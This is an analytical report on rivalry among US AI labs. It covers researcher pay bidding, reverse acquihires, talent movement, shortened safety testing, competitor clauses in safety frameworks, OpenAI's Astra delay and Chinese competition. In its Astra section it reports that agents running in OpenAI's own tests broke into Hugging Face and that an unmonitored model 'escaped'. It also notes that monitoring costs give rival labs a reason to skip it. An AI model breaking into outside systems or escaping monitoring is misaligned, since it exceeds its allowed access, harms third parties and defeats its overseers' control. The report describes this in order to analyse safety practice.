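A lab may offer more than a researcher would add to its business if it also fears what that person would do for a competitor. In an invented example, a researcher would add $60 million to Lab A's profits, and A would lose $30 million if the researcher worked for Lab B. Lab A can therefore justify paying up to

60 + 30 = $90 million.

Suppose the corresponding amounts for B are $50 million and $20 million, so B will pay up to $70 million. A wins by offering slightly more than that. If neither lab feared the other's gain, A would pay up to $60 million and B up to $50 million, so A would win with an offer just over $50 million. Fear of the rival therefore raises the researcher's pay by about $20 million without making the research any more productive.

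A sole employer would pay much less. If A and B merged and the researcher's best alternative were a $2 million job elsewhere, the merged lab would have to offer only slightly more than $2 million, even though the researcher was still worth at least $60 million to it. A no-poach agreement, in which employers promise not to recruit each other's staff, would have much the same effect. If A and B were both American, removing a foreign competitor would not change the researcher's pay.

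Bidding can also send a researcher to the lab where they would add less value. Suppose a researcher would add $40 million at lab A and $60 million at lab B. A would lose $40 million if B hired them, and B would lose $10 million if A did. A would therefore pay up to $80 million and B up to $70 million, so A would hire the researcher.

Outsiders learn less from real bids than from these examples, because they see only the price. The winning price shows roughly what the second-highest bidder would have paid, or what the researcher demanded, and the winner might have paid much more. An employer that declines to match an offer, as Apple did with Pang, may value the person at less than the offer, or it may be protecting its pay scale. Pang's package exceeded the pay of everyone at Apple except the chief executive.

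One essay argues that labs set these offers by asking how much they would lose if a rival hired the researcher. It also gives a simpler explanation, attributed to headhunters, that a frontier model costs so much to train that one good improvement to the method can pay for a very high salary. A researcher who makes a $10 billion computing budget 1 percent more productive is worth $100 million, even to a lab without competitors.

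Meta's choice of targets suggests that rivalry also mattered. Fortune (2025) cited reports that Zuckerberg personally picked out leading OpenAI staff, in what insiders called "The List". Hiring them would strengthen Meta and weaken a competitor. But it would make sense even if Meta had no wish to weaken OpenAI, since few people elsewhere had worked on models as good as OpenAI's.

Top pay was rising well before 2025. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records and found that earnings at the top 1 percent level in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. After adjusting for inflation, WIRED's first-year figure is nearly 40 times the 2021 amount. The long rise shows that AI skills became more valuable, but an increase that large in four years needs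 a further explanation. Larger computing budgets and a sudden fear of falling behind are both possible explanations.

### Hiring a start-up's leaders without buying it

A large firm can hire a whole team through a reverse acquihire, in which it recruits a start-up's founders and leading researchers and pays to license its technology without buying the company. This can avoid the notice to regulators that the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires before large acquisitions.

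Google's deal with Character.AI is the clearest example because its results are now visible. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. He left Google in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. In August 2024 Google hired him back in a $2.7 billion deal that included a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. He became a leader of the Gemini models. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return (Quartz, 2026).

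The $2.7 billion was a licence fee to Character.AI, though headlines sometimes treat it as Shazeer's pay. Such a fee goes to the start-up, whose creditors and preferred investors are usually paid first. Character.AI continued without its founders until it filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. According to 宁, Disney made the opening bid of $20 million for some of its remaining technology licences.

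Microsoft had made a similar deal with the start-up Inflection, paying $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue, and hiring almost all its staff. The venture capital firm Founder Collective estimated that Inflection's early investors recovered 1.1 to 1.5 times their money, while ordinary employees' share options were worth almost nothing. Such deals can therefore make employees less willing to join a start-up for its shares, and so reduce the number of new competitors that existing labs face.

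In the Scale AI deal, Meta hired Wang and bought 49 percent of the company, so most of the $14.3 billion paid for a stake in an existing business. Including that deal, 宁 counts at least six broadly similar deals in a little over two years, worth more than $40 billion in total. About half of that total is Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, which designs chips and does not train frontier models.

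Regulators have examined these deals but reached few conclusions. 钟 reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in 2025 that such arrangements might be unfair competition, and that the Justice Department investigated Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC announced a review of deals that combine licensing and hiring. The Justice Department opened a case on Nvidia and Groq, and three senators wrote the following month that such deals were effectively mergers. Neither the review nor the Groq case had produced a result by early November.

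### Who stayed and who left?

Some of Meta's recruits left or threatened to leave within weeks, according to the August 2025 press report *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Meta replied that some turnover was normal and that most of those leaving had been there for years. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) noted that several of Meta's prized recruits had left quickly, some for OpenAI. Later moves at other labs followed the same pattern.

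The table traces six well-known researchers. Apart from the start-ups that they founded, every employer in it is a large US lab.

| Researcher | Employers, in order |
|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | Google; Character.AI; Google (2024); OpenAI (June 2026) |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind; Anthropic (announced June 2026) |
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta; OpenAI; Thinking Machines; Meta (2025), leaving in September 2026 |
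| Luke Metz | OpenAI; Thinking Machines; OpenAI (2026); Meta (August 2026) |
| Barret Zoph | OpenAI; Thinking Machines; OpenAI (2026); Google (2026) |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI; Thinking Machines; OpenAI, reportedly (July 2026) |

Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Singh, in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, reported his decision within two days of Shazeer's. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described both departures as genuine moves between labs, unlike the absorption of a failing start-up, and noted that a prominent departure can lead to others. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic.

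Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, lost four co-founders in a year. According to Palazzolo, the start-up had recently been discussing a valuation above $50 billion when OpenAI hired several of its staff in January 2026, and some of its investors had no warning. Luke Metz joined Meta only a few months after returning to OpenAI, and Meta was still recruiting in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

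Data on thousands of employees give a less dramatic picture than the famous names.

| Data from | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| SignalFire | 2023–24 | Eight moves from OpenAI to Anthropic for each move the other way; almost 11 from DeepMind |
| Zeki Data | 2025 | Joiners per leaver: 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI, 3 at Meta |
| Zeki Data | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 joiners per leaver at DeepMind, down from 12 in the second quarter of 2023 |
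| People in AI | Year to August 2026 | At Meta, 778 research scientists joined and 785 left |

SignalFire (2025), a report from a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles from before Meta's campaign. Its ratios partly reflect the size of the labs. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic and every engineer were equally likely to switch, three would move to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. The reported eight-to-one ratio would still show a clear preference for Anthropic, but a weaker one than eight to one. Press articles were still quoting the ratio in August 2026, although SignalFire (2026), the firm's next annual report, did not update it.

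According to the same 2025 report, 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits stayed at least two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta as a whole. Anthropic's retention rate was only two percentage points higher than DeepMind's, even though many more engineers were moving from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way.

People in AI, a talent data firm that 宁 cites, estimated that 19 percent of Meta's research scientists left in a year, which implies a pool of about 4,100. This doesn't show that the expensive recruits left, because Meta's famous 2025 hires were a tiny part of that pool. The company could have kept all of them and still lost seven more scientists than it gained.

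Anthropic's researchers had a median tenure of only 0.8 years in the same data, but growth could explain this without high turnover. The pool had grown by 150 percent in a year. If a lab grows steadily at that rate and nobody leaves, half its staff will have arrived within about the past nine months.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the most detailed figures on where people went. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 percent went to three US competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 to 18.6 percent, while Anthropic and the French company Mistral gained the most there.

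Zeki also described a net loss of language model specialists at DeepMind, based on percentages that do not establish one. Specialists made up 19.2 percent of leavers and 15.6 percent of joiners. With two joiners for each leaver, DeepMind would lose about 19 specialists and gain about 31 for every 100 departures. The number of specialists probably grew, even though their share of the staff fell.

People also leave labs for reasons other than a better offer. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers left xAI after SpaceX bought it in February 2026, some of them through layoffs and firings. Several DeepMind staff told Nolan that the company had become too focused on products. Four senior Google researchers, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 to found a company called Discovery Loop.

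### Does the bidding speed up the frontier?

Hiring a researcher from another lab can speed up development even though the total number of researchers stays the same, because the new employer gains knowledge without the old one losing it. Axios's June 2026 article lists what leading researchers bring beyond papers and code: judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience with very large experiments, and the ability to recruit others.

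Recruiting advances the frontier when each lab has useful methods the other lacks. Otherwise, it mostly helps the weaker lab catch up. Suppose Lab A has a method that cuts training costs by 20 percent, and Lab B has a different one that cuts them by 10 percent. A researcher who takes A's method to B lowers B's cost to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the original, while A's stays at 80 percent. On the same budget, B can now train a better model than either lab could before. If B had no useful method of its own, the same hire would only bring it level with A.

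Meta in 2025 was closer to the second case. According to 杨, by September 2026 it had released competitive models and a very cheap programming agent but was still trying to get back into the race. The recruits may have brought those releases forward, but Meta was also spending heavily on computing, and nobody can observe how it would have done without them. A lab that catches up can still give the leaders more reason to hurry.

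The law limits how much knowledge recruits can bring to a new employer. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. Labs have become more secretive. DeepMind tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive work, partly to keep competitors from benefiting. When labs publish fewer of their ideas, hiring the people who know those ideas becomes more valuable.

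**Disruption.** A departure can interrupt a project and unsettle the people who remain. By August 2025 Meta had announced its fourth reorganisation of AI work in six months, so its new recruits were joining teams that kept changing. For illustration, a researcher who needs three months to become fully productive and changes jobs every two years would spend an eighth of their time settling in. Researchers can reduce the disruption by choosing when to leave. Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

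Recruiting also takes staff and money that a lab could use elsewhere. SignalFire's 2026 report found that 9.2 percent of employees at six frontier labs worked in human resources and recruiting, a higher share than at large technology companies. The pay is small compared with the cost of hardware. If ten people had accepted the largest package WIRED reported, Meta would have owed them $750 million a year. The four largest cloud companies, which may not include Meta, planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, about a thousand times as much.

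High pay could produce a more lasting speedup in AI by bringing talented people into the field. Research and engineering hiring at the companies Zeki follows grew by 23 percent a year from 2022, so the labs were not just exchanging the same staff. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* reported that nearly 20 percent of AI labs' new hires came from big technology companies. OpenAI runs a residency that requires no degree or work experience in AI, but applicants must meet a very high standard in mathematics and programming.

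The labs also recruit from universities. The Atlantic counted more than 80 professors whom Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had hired from US universities in recent years, according to 钟. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry earned 63 percent more than similar colleagues who changed jobs within academia. They also published 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained far more patents. Companies can use their work sooner, but other researchers learn less from it, and universities may train fewer successors. The study's earnings data end in 2021, so they don't show the effect of Meta's offers.

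Bidding for experienced researchers probably has a small effect on the frontier in the short run. The 16 hires that DeepLearning.AI counted are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in Zeki's data. They would have to be extraordinarily productive, and much more useful at Meta than in their previous jobs, to change the industry's pace by themselves. People entering the field are more likely to change it, but most of them need years to gain the experience that labs pay so much for.

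Some researchers told Axios that their bargaining power could fall as AI automates more of their work. That gives them a reason to accept a large offer now, and a lab that expects the same change has a reason to pay for scarce expertise while it still matters.

### Researchers who choose on mission or safety

Besides pay, researchers care about computing power, influence and whether they trust a lab's leaders. If someone would give up $20 million to stay at a lab whose aims they share, a rival has to offer $20 million more to hire them. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 over safety concerns. Competition for researchers like him gives labs a commercial reason to be more careful about safety, which may be why rivals paid attention to the practices that had attracted recruits to Anthropic.

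This pressure weakens as a lab becomes a good place to get rich. Unlike Google and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI can offer shares that might rise sharply when the companies go public. A source told Axios that Amodei was worried about new recruits coming for the money instead of the mission. He still refuses to raise pay to fend off rivals, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), but Anthropic's ordinary packages are already generous. The same article relays an unverified online story about an applicant who deleted old posts supporting open-source AI and practised calling it a security risk before the company's culture interview. Anthropic reportedly hired the applicant for $1 million a year.

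## Has rivalry between US labs cut safety work?

Rivalry between US labs probably shortened OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4o in May 2024. The evidence from later years is weaker. In 2025 testers described much shorter evaluations at OpenAI, and in 2026 Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped a promise to pause development, but neither case can be clearly traced to pressure from a particular US company. Labs have also delayed models for safety reasons while under pressure from rivals, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

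These cases matter because hurry counts as racing only if a lab gives something up for it. A lab can move a launch by an hour without giving anything up, but to launch weeks early it has to shorten some of its work. Testing is easy to shorten because evaluators need a finished or nearly finished model and so do much of their work last. Suppose a lab plans to finish a model six weeks before launch and test it for four. If training then runs two weeks late and the lab launches three weeks early, only one week is left for testing.

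### One week to test GPT-4o

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply them. In July 2024 the Washington Post (reprinted by the Sun Journal) reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. According to the article, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

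A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week. He said this was long enough but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." A company spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future. She added that the company had initially held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them. GPT-4o's voice mode may therefore have been delayed partly as a precaution and partly because it was unfinished.

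OpenAI had also prepared for a short test period. In April its leaders agreed that if the evaluations found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fallback version could not protect users against problems that a week of testing was too short to find. OpenAI's internal safety advisers also had limited time to study the results.

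The article does not name a rival, but OpenAI probably chose that Monday because Google's annual conference began the next day. If so, GPT-4o had less testing time because of a US competitor's schedule. Nobody has said when OpenAI would otherwise have launched, so the amount of testing time lost is unknown. The effect on this model may have been small, because employees expected it to pass the tests. They objected mainly that OpenAI treated its new safety process as an afterthought.

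Complaints about haste at OpenAI extended beyond GPT-4o. Jan Leike, who resigned days after its launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He had left in February, so he was describing earlier products. Neither man blamed a competitor in the remarks quoted here.

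### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months to test GPT-4 but by then sometimes got less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside.

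TechBriefly (2025) relayed a claim that some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's o3 before its release. However, OpenAI had previewed o3 in December 2024, so it could have spent months testing earlier versions, though perhaps not the final one.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published four days after the newspaper report, gives another explanation for shorter tests. OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Under the new rules, every covered model goes through these tests, and slower work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies, follows when the company's safety advisers want more evidence.

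A simple model shows how much lost time better tools could make up for. Suppose testers working by hand have a steady chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw, and take four weeks on average to find it. Their chance of finding it within *t* weeks is 1 − e^(−t/4).

| Length and method of testing | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 26 weeks by hand | 99.8% |
| 1 week by hand | 22% |
| 1 week with tools ten times as fast | 92% |

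Faster tools can therefore make up for most of the lost time, but only for flaws they can detect. If finding a flaw takes a human expert or a long laboratory study, the chance stays at 22 percent.

OpenAI may also have had less to test for. When it updated the framework, it said that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

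These explanations do not rule out rivalry. OpenAI automated its tests partly because it was releasing models more often, and competition may be one reason for the more frequent releases. The eight accounts are good evidence that testing got shorter, but they don't reliably show which competitors OpenAI was racing. City AM named Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) stressed open-weight developers such as China's DeepSeek. Neither connected the shorter tests to a particular launch by any of these companies.

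Other labs launched models without safety reports, which are usually called model cards or system cards. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card of its own, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and published one in August. These gaps show that outsiders could not check the safety work at launch, but a lab may have run every test and written up the results late. The gaps also don't show which rival, if any, a lab was responding to.

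### What the labs' policies say about rivals

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In 2025 OpenAI wrote a separate rule for cases in which a competitor is less careful.

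OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High for models that make existing routes to severe harm much easier and Critical for models that open new ones. If "another frontier AI model developer" releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The clause does not distinguish between American and foreign developers.

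OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still have stronger ones than a careless rival. If its safeguards blocked 99 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 90 percent, OpenAI could drop to 91 percent and still block more than the rival. It would then let through 90 of every 1,000 dangerous requests instead of 10. The argument for allowing this is that someone OpenAI refused could go to the rival anyway.

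*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes limits to that argument. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using a poorly protected model, so a second such model adds to them. A lab also can't easily evaluate a rival's model or see all of its safeguards, and may wrongly conclude that the rival is careless. The paper compares the clause to an airline asking a regulator for weaker safety rules because a competitor has had more deaths.

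Researchers found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks compared their own risks with those of other developers' models, openly or by implication.

| Company | What its framework allowed or considered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Loosening its limits in an "extreme emergency", after consulting the government |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lowering safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
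| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Making its adoption of safety measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | What a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | What a model adds to public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lowering safeguards under the conditions described above |

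Google DeepMind removed its sentence in September 2025, although it could still relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. The wording that Williams and colleagues report does not name any rival company or country. Anthropic's 2024 clause is a small hint that the company had American rivals in mind, because it said that in such a case it would also press for US regulation, which would work best against an American developer.

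With so many of these clauses, one careless release could lead several labs to lower their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues also warn of a slower decline, which could happen if each lab accepts a small increase in risk over what is already available and the increases add up. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and its posts about Astra in August and September 2026 describe tighter safeguards.

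Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It argued, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

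Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement carried by Firstpost. In these statements, Anthropic admits with unusual directness that rivals affected a safety policy, but it does not name them. OpenAI is an obvious candidate because, less than three weeks earlier, it had launched a competing model on the same morning as Claude Opus 4.6. Chinese developers and xAI would also fit the description. Anthropic also has a reason to blame competitors, since doing so makes a weaker promise look unavoidable.

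The change was less abrupt than some headlines suggested, because Anthropic had allowed itself since October 2024 to lower its safeguards if another developer failed to match them. Semafor described the new policy as replacing an automatic stop with more flexible responses. The policy also provides for regular risk reports and outside review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the 8 July version.

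Dropping Anthropic's promise to pause makes a future cut in safety work easier, though it doesn't in itself mean the company has skipped a test. Competitors also now have less reason to expect Anthropic to stop if it falls behind on safety.

### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026 despite intense competition with Anthropic. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the model. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

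The pause affected training as well as the release. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

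Some of the slowdown continues after the pause because the new monitoring uses computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the monitoring as taking a fifth of the machine. OpenAI's own estimate is narrower, at about 20 percent of the computing used to run the monitored models. If running the model accounts for 60 percent of the computing in a training run, monitoring adds 0.6 × 20 = 12 percent to the total. On the same chips, a ten-week run would take just over 11 weeks. A rival that skipped the monitoring would save more than a week on each run, so competition gives labs a reason to cut it.

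Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the extra weeks from that of safety training it had already planned, so these figures don't measure what the delay achieved.

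The delay came after an accident and followed OpenAI's existing framework, which calls for a halt in development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the revision. Its models' abilities had advanced faster than its safety rules, which could be a result of racing or of research that went better than expected.

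The Hugging Face break-in also shows how a lab can neglect safety work without a rival being involved. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. No public evidence shows that haste caused this misjudgment, though a company in less of a hurry might have assessed the model more carefully.

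### Competition can also protect safety work

Same-day launches do not necessarily mean less testing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 within hours of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but said the model had gone through its most rigorous testing so far for alignment, or whether a model behaves as intended. Outside groups also evaluated it, and it had the same level of safeguards as the more advanced Fable 5.1, according to Nolan. This is mostly the company's own description, which doesn't include how long the tests took, but the launch is still a poor example of rivalry cutting safety work.

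Competition for researchers can also help safety work. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best scientists. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, but their influence has limits. OpenAI fired three employees around the same time, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

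Customers may also reward caution. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract buyers and partners, and that careful firms are better prepared for future rules. These benefits are largest where customers can tell careful labs from careless ones, but few customers know whether evaluators had one week or six.

### Holding back a release without slowing development

A lab can delay a launch and continue developing at full speed. Its staff can use the unreleased model to write code and design experiments, and can train the next model while customers wait. Suppose a lab finishes a model every four months and holds each one for three months before release. Customers get each model three months later, but the lab still finishes a new one every four months. The delay slows research only if the lost sales leave less money for it, or if the lab needs to learn from customers'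 use to improve the next model.

OpenAI's framework sets different requirements for release and development. A model at the High level generally needs protections against misuse before outside release, but development can continue with suitable security. At the Critical level, the lab must also have safeguards during development. A lab with a High-level model could therefore cancel the launch, appear cautious and still train the model's successor on schedule. Astra's delay set OpenAI back more than a cancelled launch alone would have, because the company also stopped some training.

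The reports in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models too dangerous to release are evidence against the simplest version of racing, in which each lab sells whatever it has as soon as it can. But the labs had already built those models, and rivalry may have hurried that work. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse by customers, but it protects less against damage by the model itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running in OpenAI's own tests.

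## Would the rivalry continue without a foreign competitor?

Most of the rivalry between US labs would probably continue if their foreign competitors disappeared. US labs were already timing launches against each other, undercutting each other's prices and hiring each other's researchers before any Chinese lab became a prominent competitor. Without Chinese models, though, US labs would face less pressure from cheap open-weight models, and opponents of AI regulation would lose one of their main arguments.

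Nobody can directly observe how US labs would compete without a foreign rival. The nearest evidence comes from the years before DeepSeek became famous, from how US labs have responded to Chinese and American launches, and from competition among AI companies inside China.

### Before and after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, rated it about equal to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. At those prices, the sample job from the earlier price comparison (10 million tokens read, 2 million written) would have cost $9.88, against $270 with o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported spending only about $5.6 million on computing power to train the underlying model, though later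 analyses questioned its figures.

The table compares US labs' conduct before and after that launch.

| Behaviour | Up to the end of 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing launches | ChatGPT, Bard and GPT-4o | GPT-5.2, and perhaps the launches of February 2026 |
| Cutting prices | OpenAI's prices down nearly 90%; Google at half of OpenAI's | 80% off o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Recruiting | Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI | Pay offers of up to $300 million over four years |
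| Shortening safety tests | One week for GPT-4o | Some OpenAI tests lasting days |
| Comparing risks with rivals' in safety rules | Anthropic | At least five more companies |

All of this behaviour began before R1. After R1, pay offers grew much larger, and more companies wrote comparisons with other developers into their safety rules. OpenAI's 80 percent price cut on Luna, three weeks after its release, was also new.

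The earlier period had some Chinese competition, since DeepSeek was already selling a very cheap model in 2024, but US companies also put plenty of pressure on prices. According to *Prices Tumble*, Microsoft sold access to Meta's largest open-weight Llama model at roughly half the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Amazon launched its Nova models in December 2024, a month before R1. The sample job cost $14.40 with Nova Pro and $45 with GPT-4o.

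The industry also grew so fast after January 2025 that almost any kind of competitive behaviour would have become more common. Taboga estimated weekly traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace in trillions of tokens. The US column covers closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from four US labs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
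| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 |

Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Labs with more money can pay researchers more, whoever their rivals are. Labs with more products also launch on the same day more often by chance. If two labs each go from 10 to 20 launches a year, the expected number of these coincidences rises from 0.4 to 1.6 a year.

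The timing of the changes does not fit R1 very well either. In the year after its release, OpenRouter traffic to the four US labs' closed models grew 14-fold and traffic to all other models grew 15-fold, so the labs' share barely moved. In the next six months, traffic to the labs' closed models grew less than threefold while traffic to the others grew almost 16-fold, and the labs' share fell from 62 to 23 percent. The other models include American open-weight ones, but the figures suggest that outside competition for these customers became much stronger in 2026, a year after DeepSeek's breakthrough. OpenAI cut Luna's price at the end of those six months.

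Zhang and colleagues found that prices of US models barely moved in the eight weeks after R1 drew attention. Meta's expensive recruiting campaign began five months after R1, and its main target was OpenAI.

### Replies to Chinese and American launches

A week after R1's launch, Altman called the model impressive and promised to "pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* quotes him saying in the same post that OpenAI was mostly excited to carry on with its research roadmap. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that the early releases would involve o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. R1 therefore prompted Altman to promise earlier releases, but his post suggested that OpenAI's research plans had not changed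 much.

US companies later released more open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, and Taboga counts this as part of their response. Only gpt-oss fits the explanation well, because Google had released the first Gemma models in February 2024, before R1. Even gpt-oss came more than six months after R1.

US companies spent more on computing after R1's release, even though its low reported training cost could have persuaded them to spend less. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that the largest could spend over $1 trillion in 2027. Fear of China could explain the increase, but so could domestic competition or growing customer demand.

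Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model topped a popular ranking for designing web pages and came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the index cost $2,437 with K3, only 29 percent less than the $3,443 it cost with Sol, and K3 was less than half as fast. Moonshot also ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers within days of the release.

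OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Kimi K3 "pretty good" and estimated that China was about four months behind overall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. In May, Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, Axios reported. The estimates cover different things, but neither executive described China as about to take the lead.

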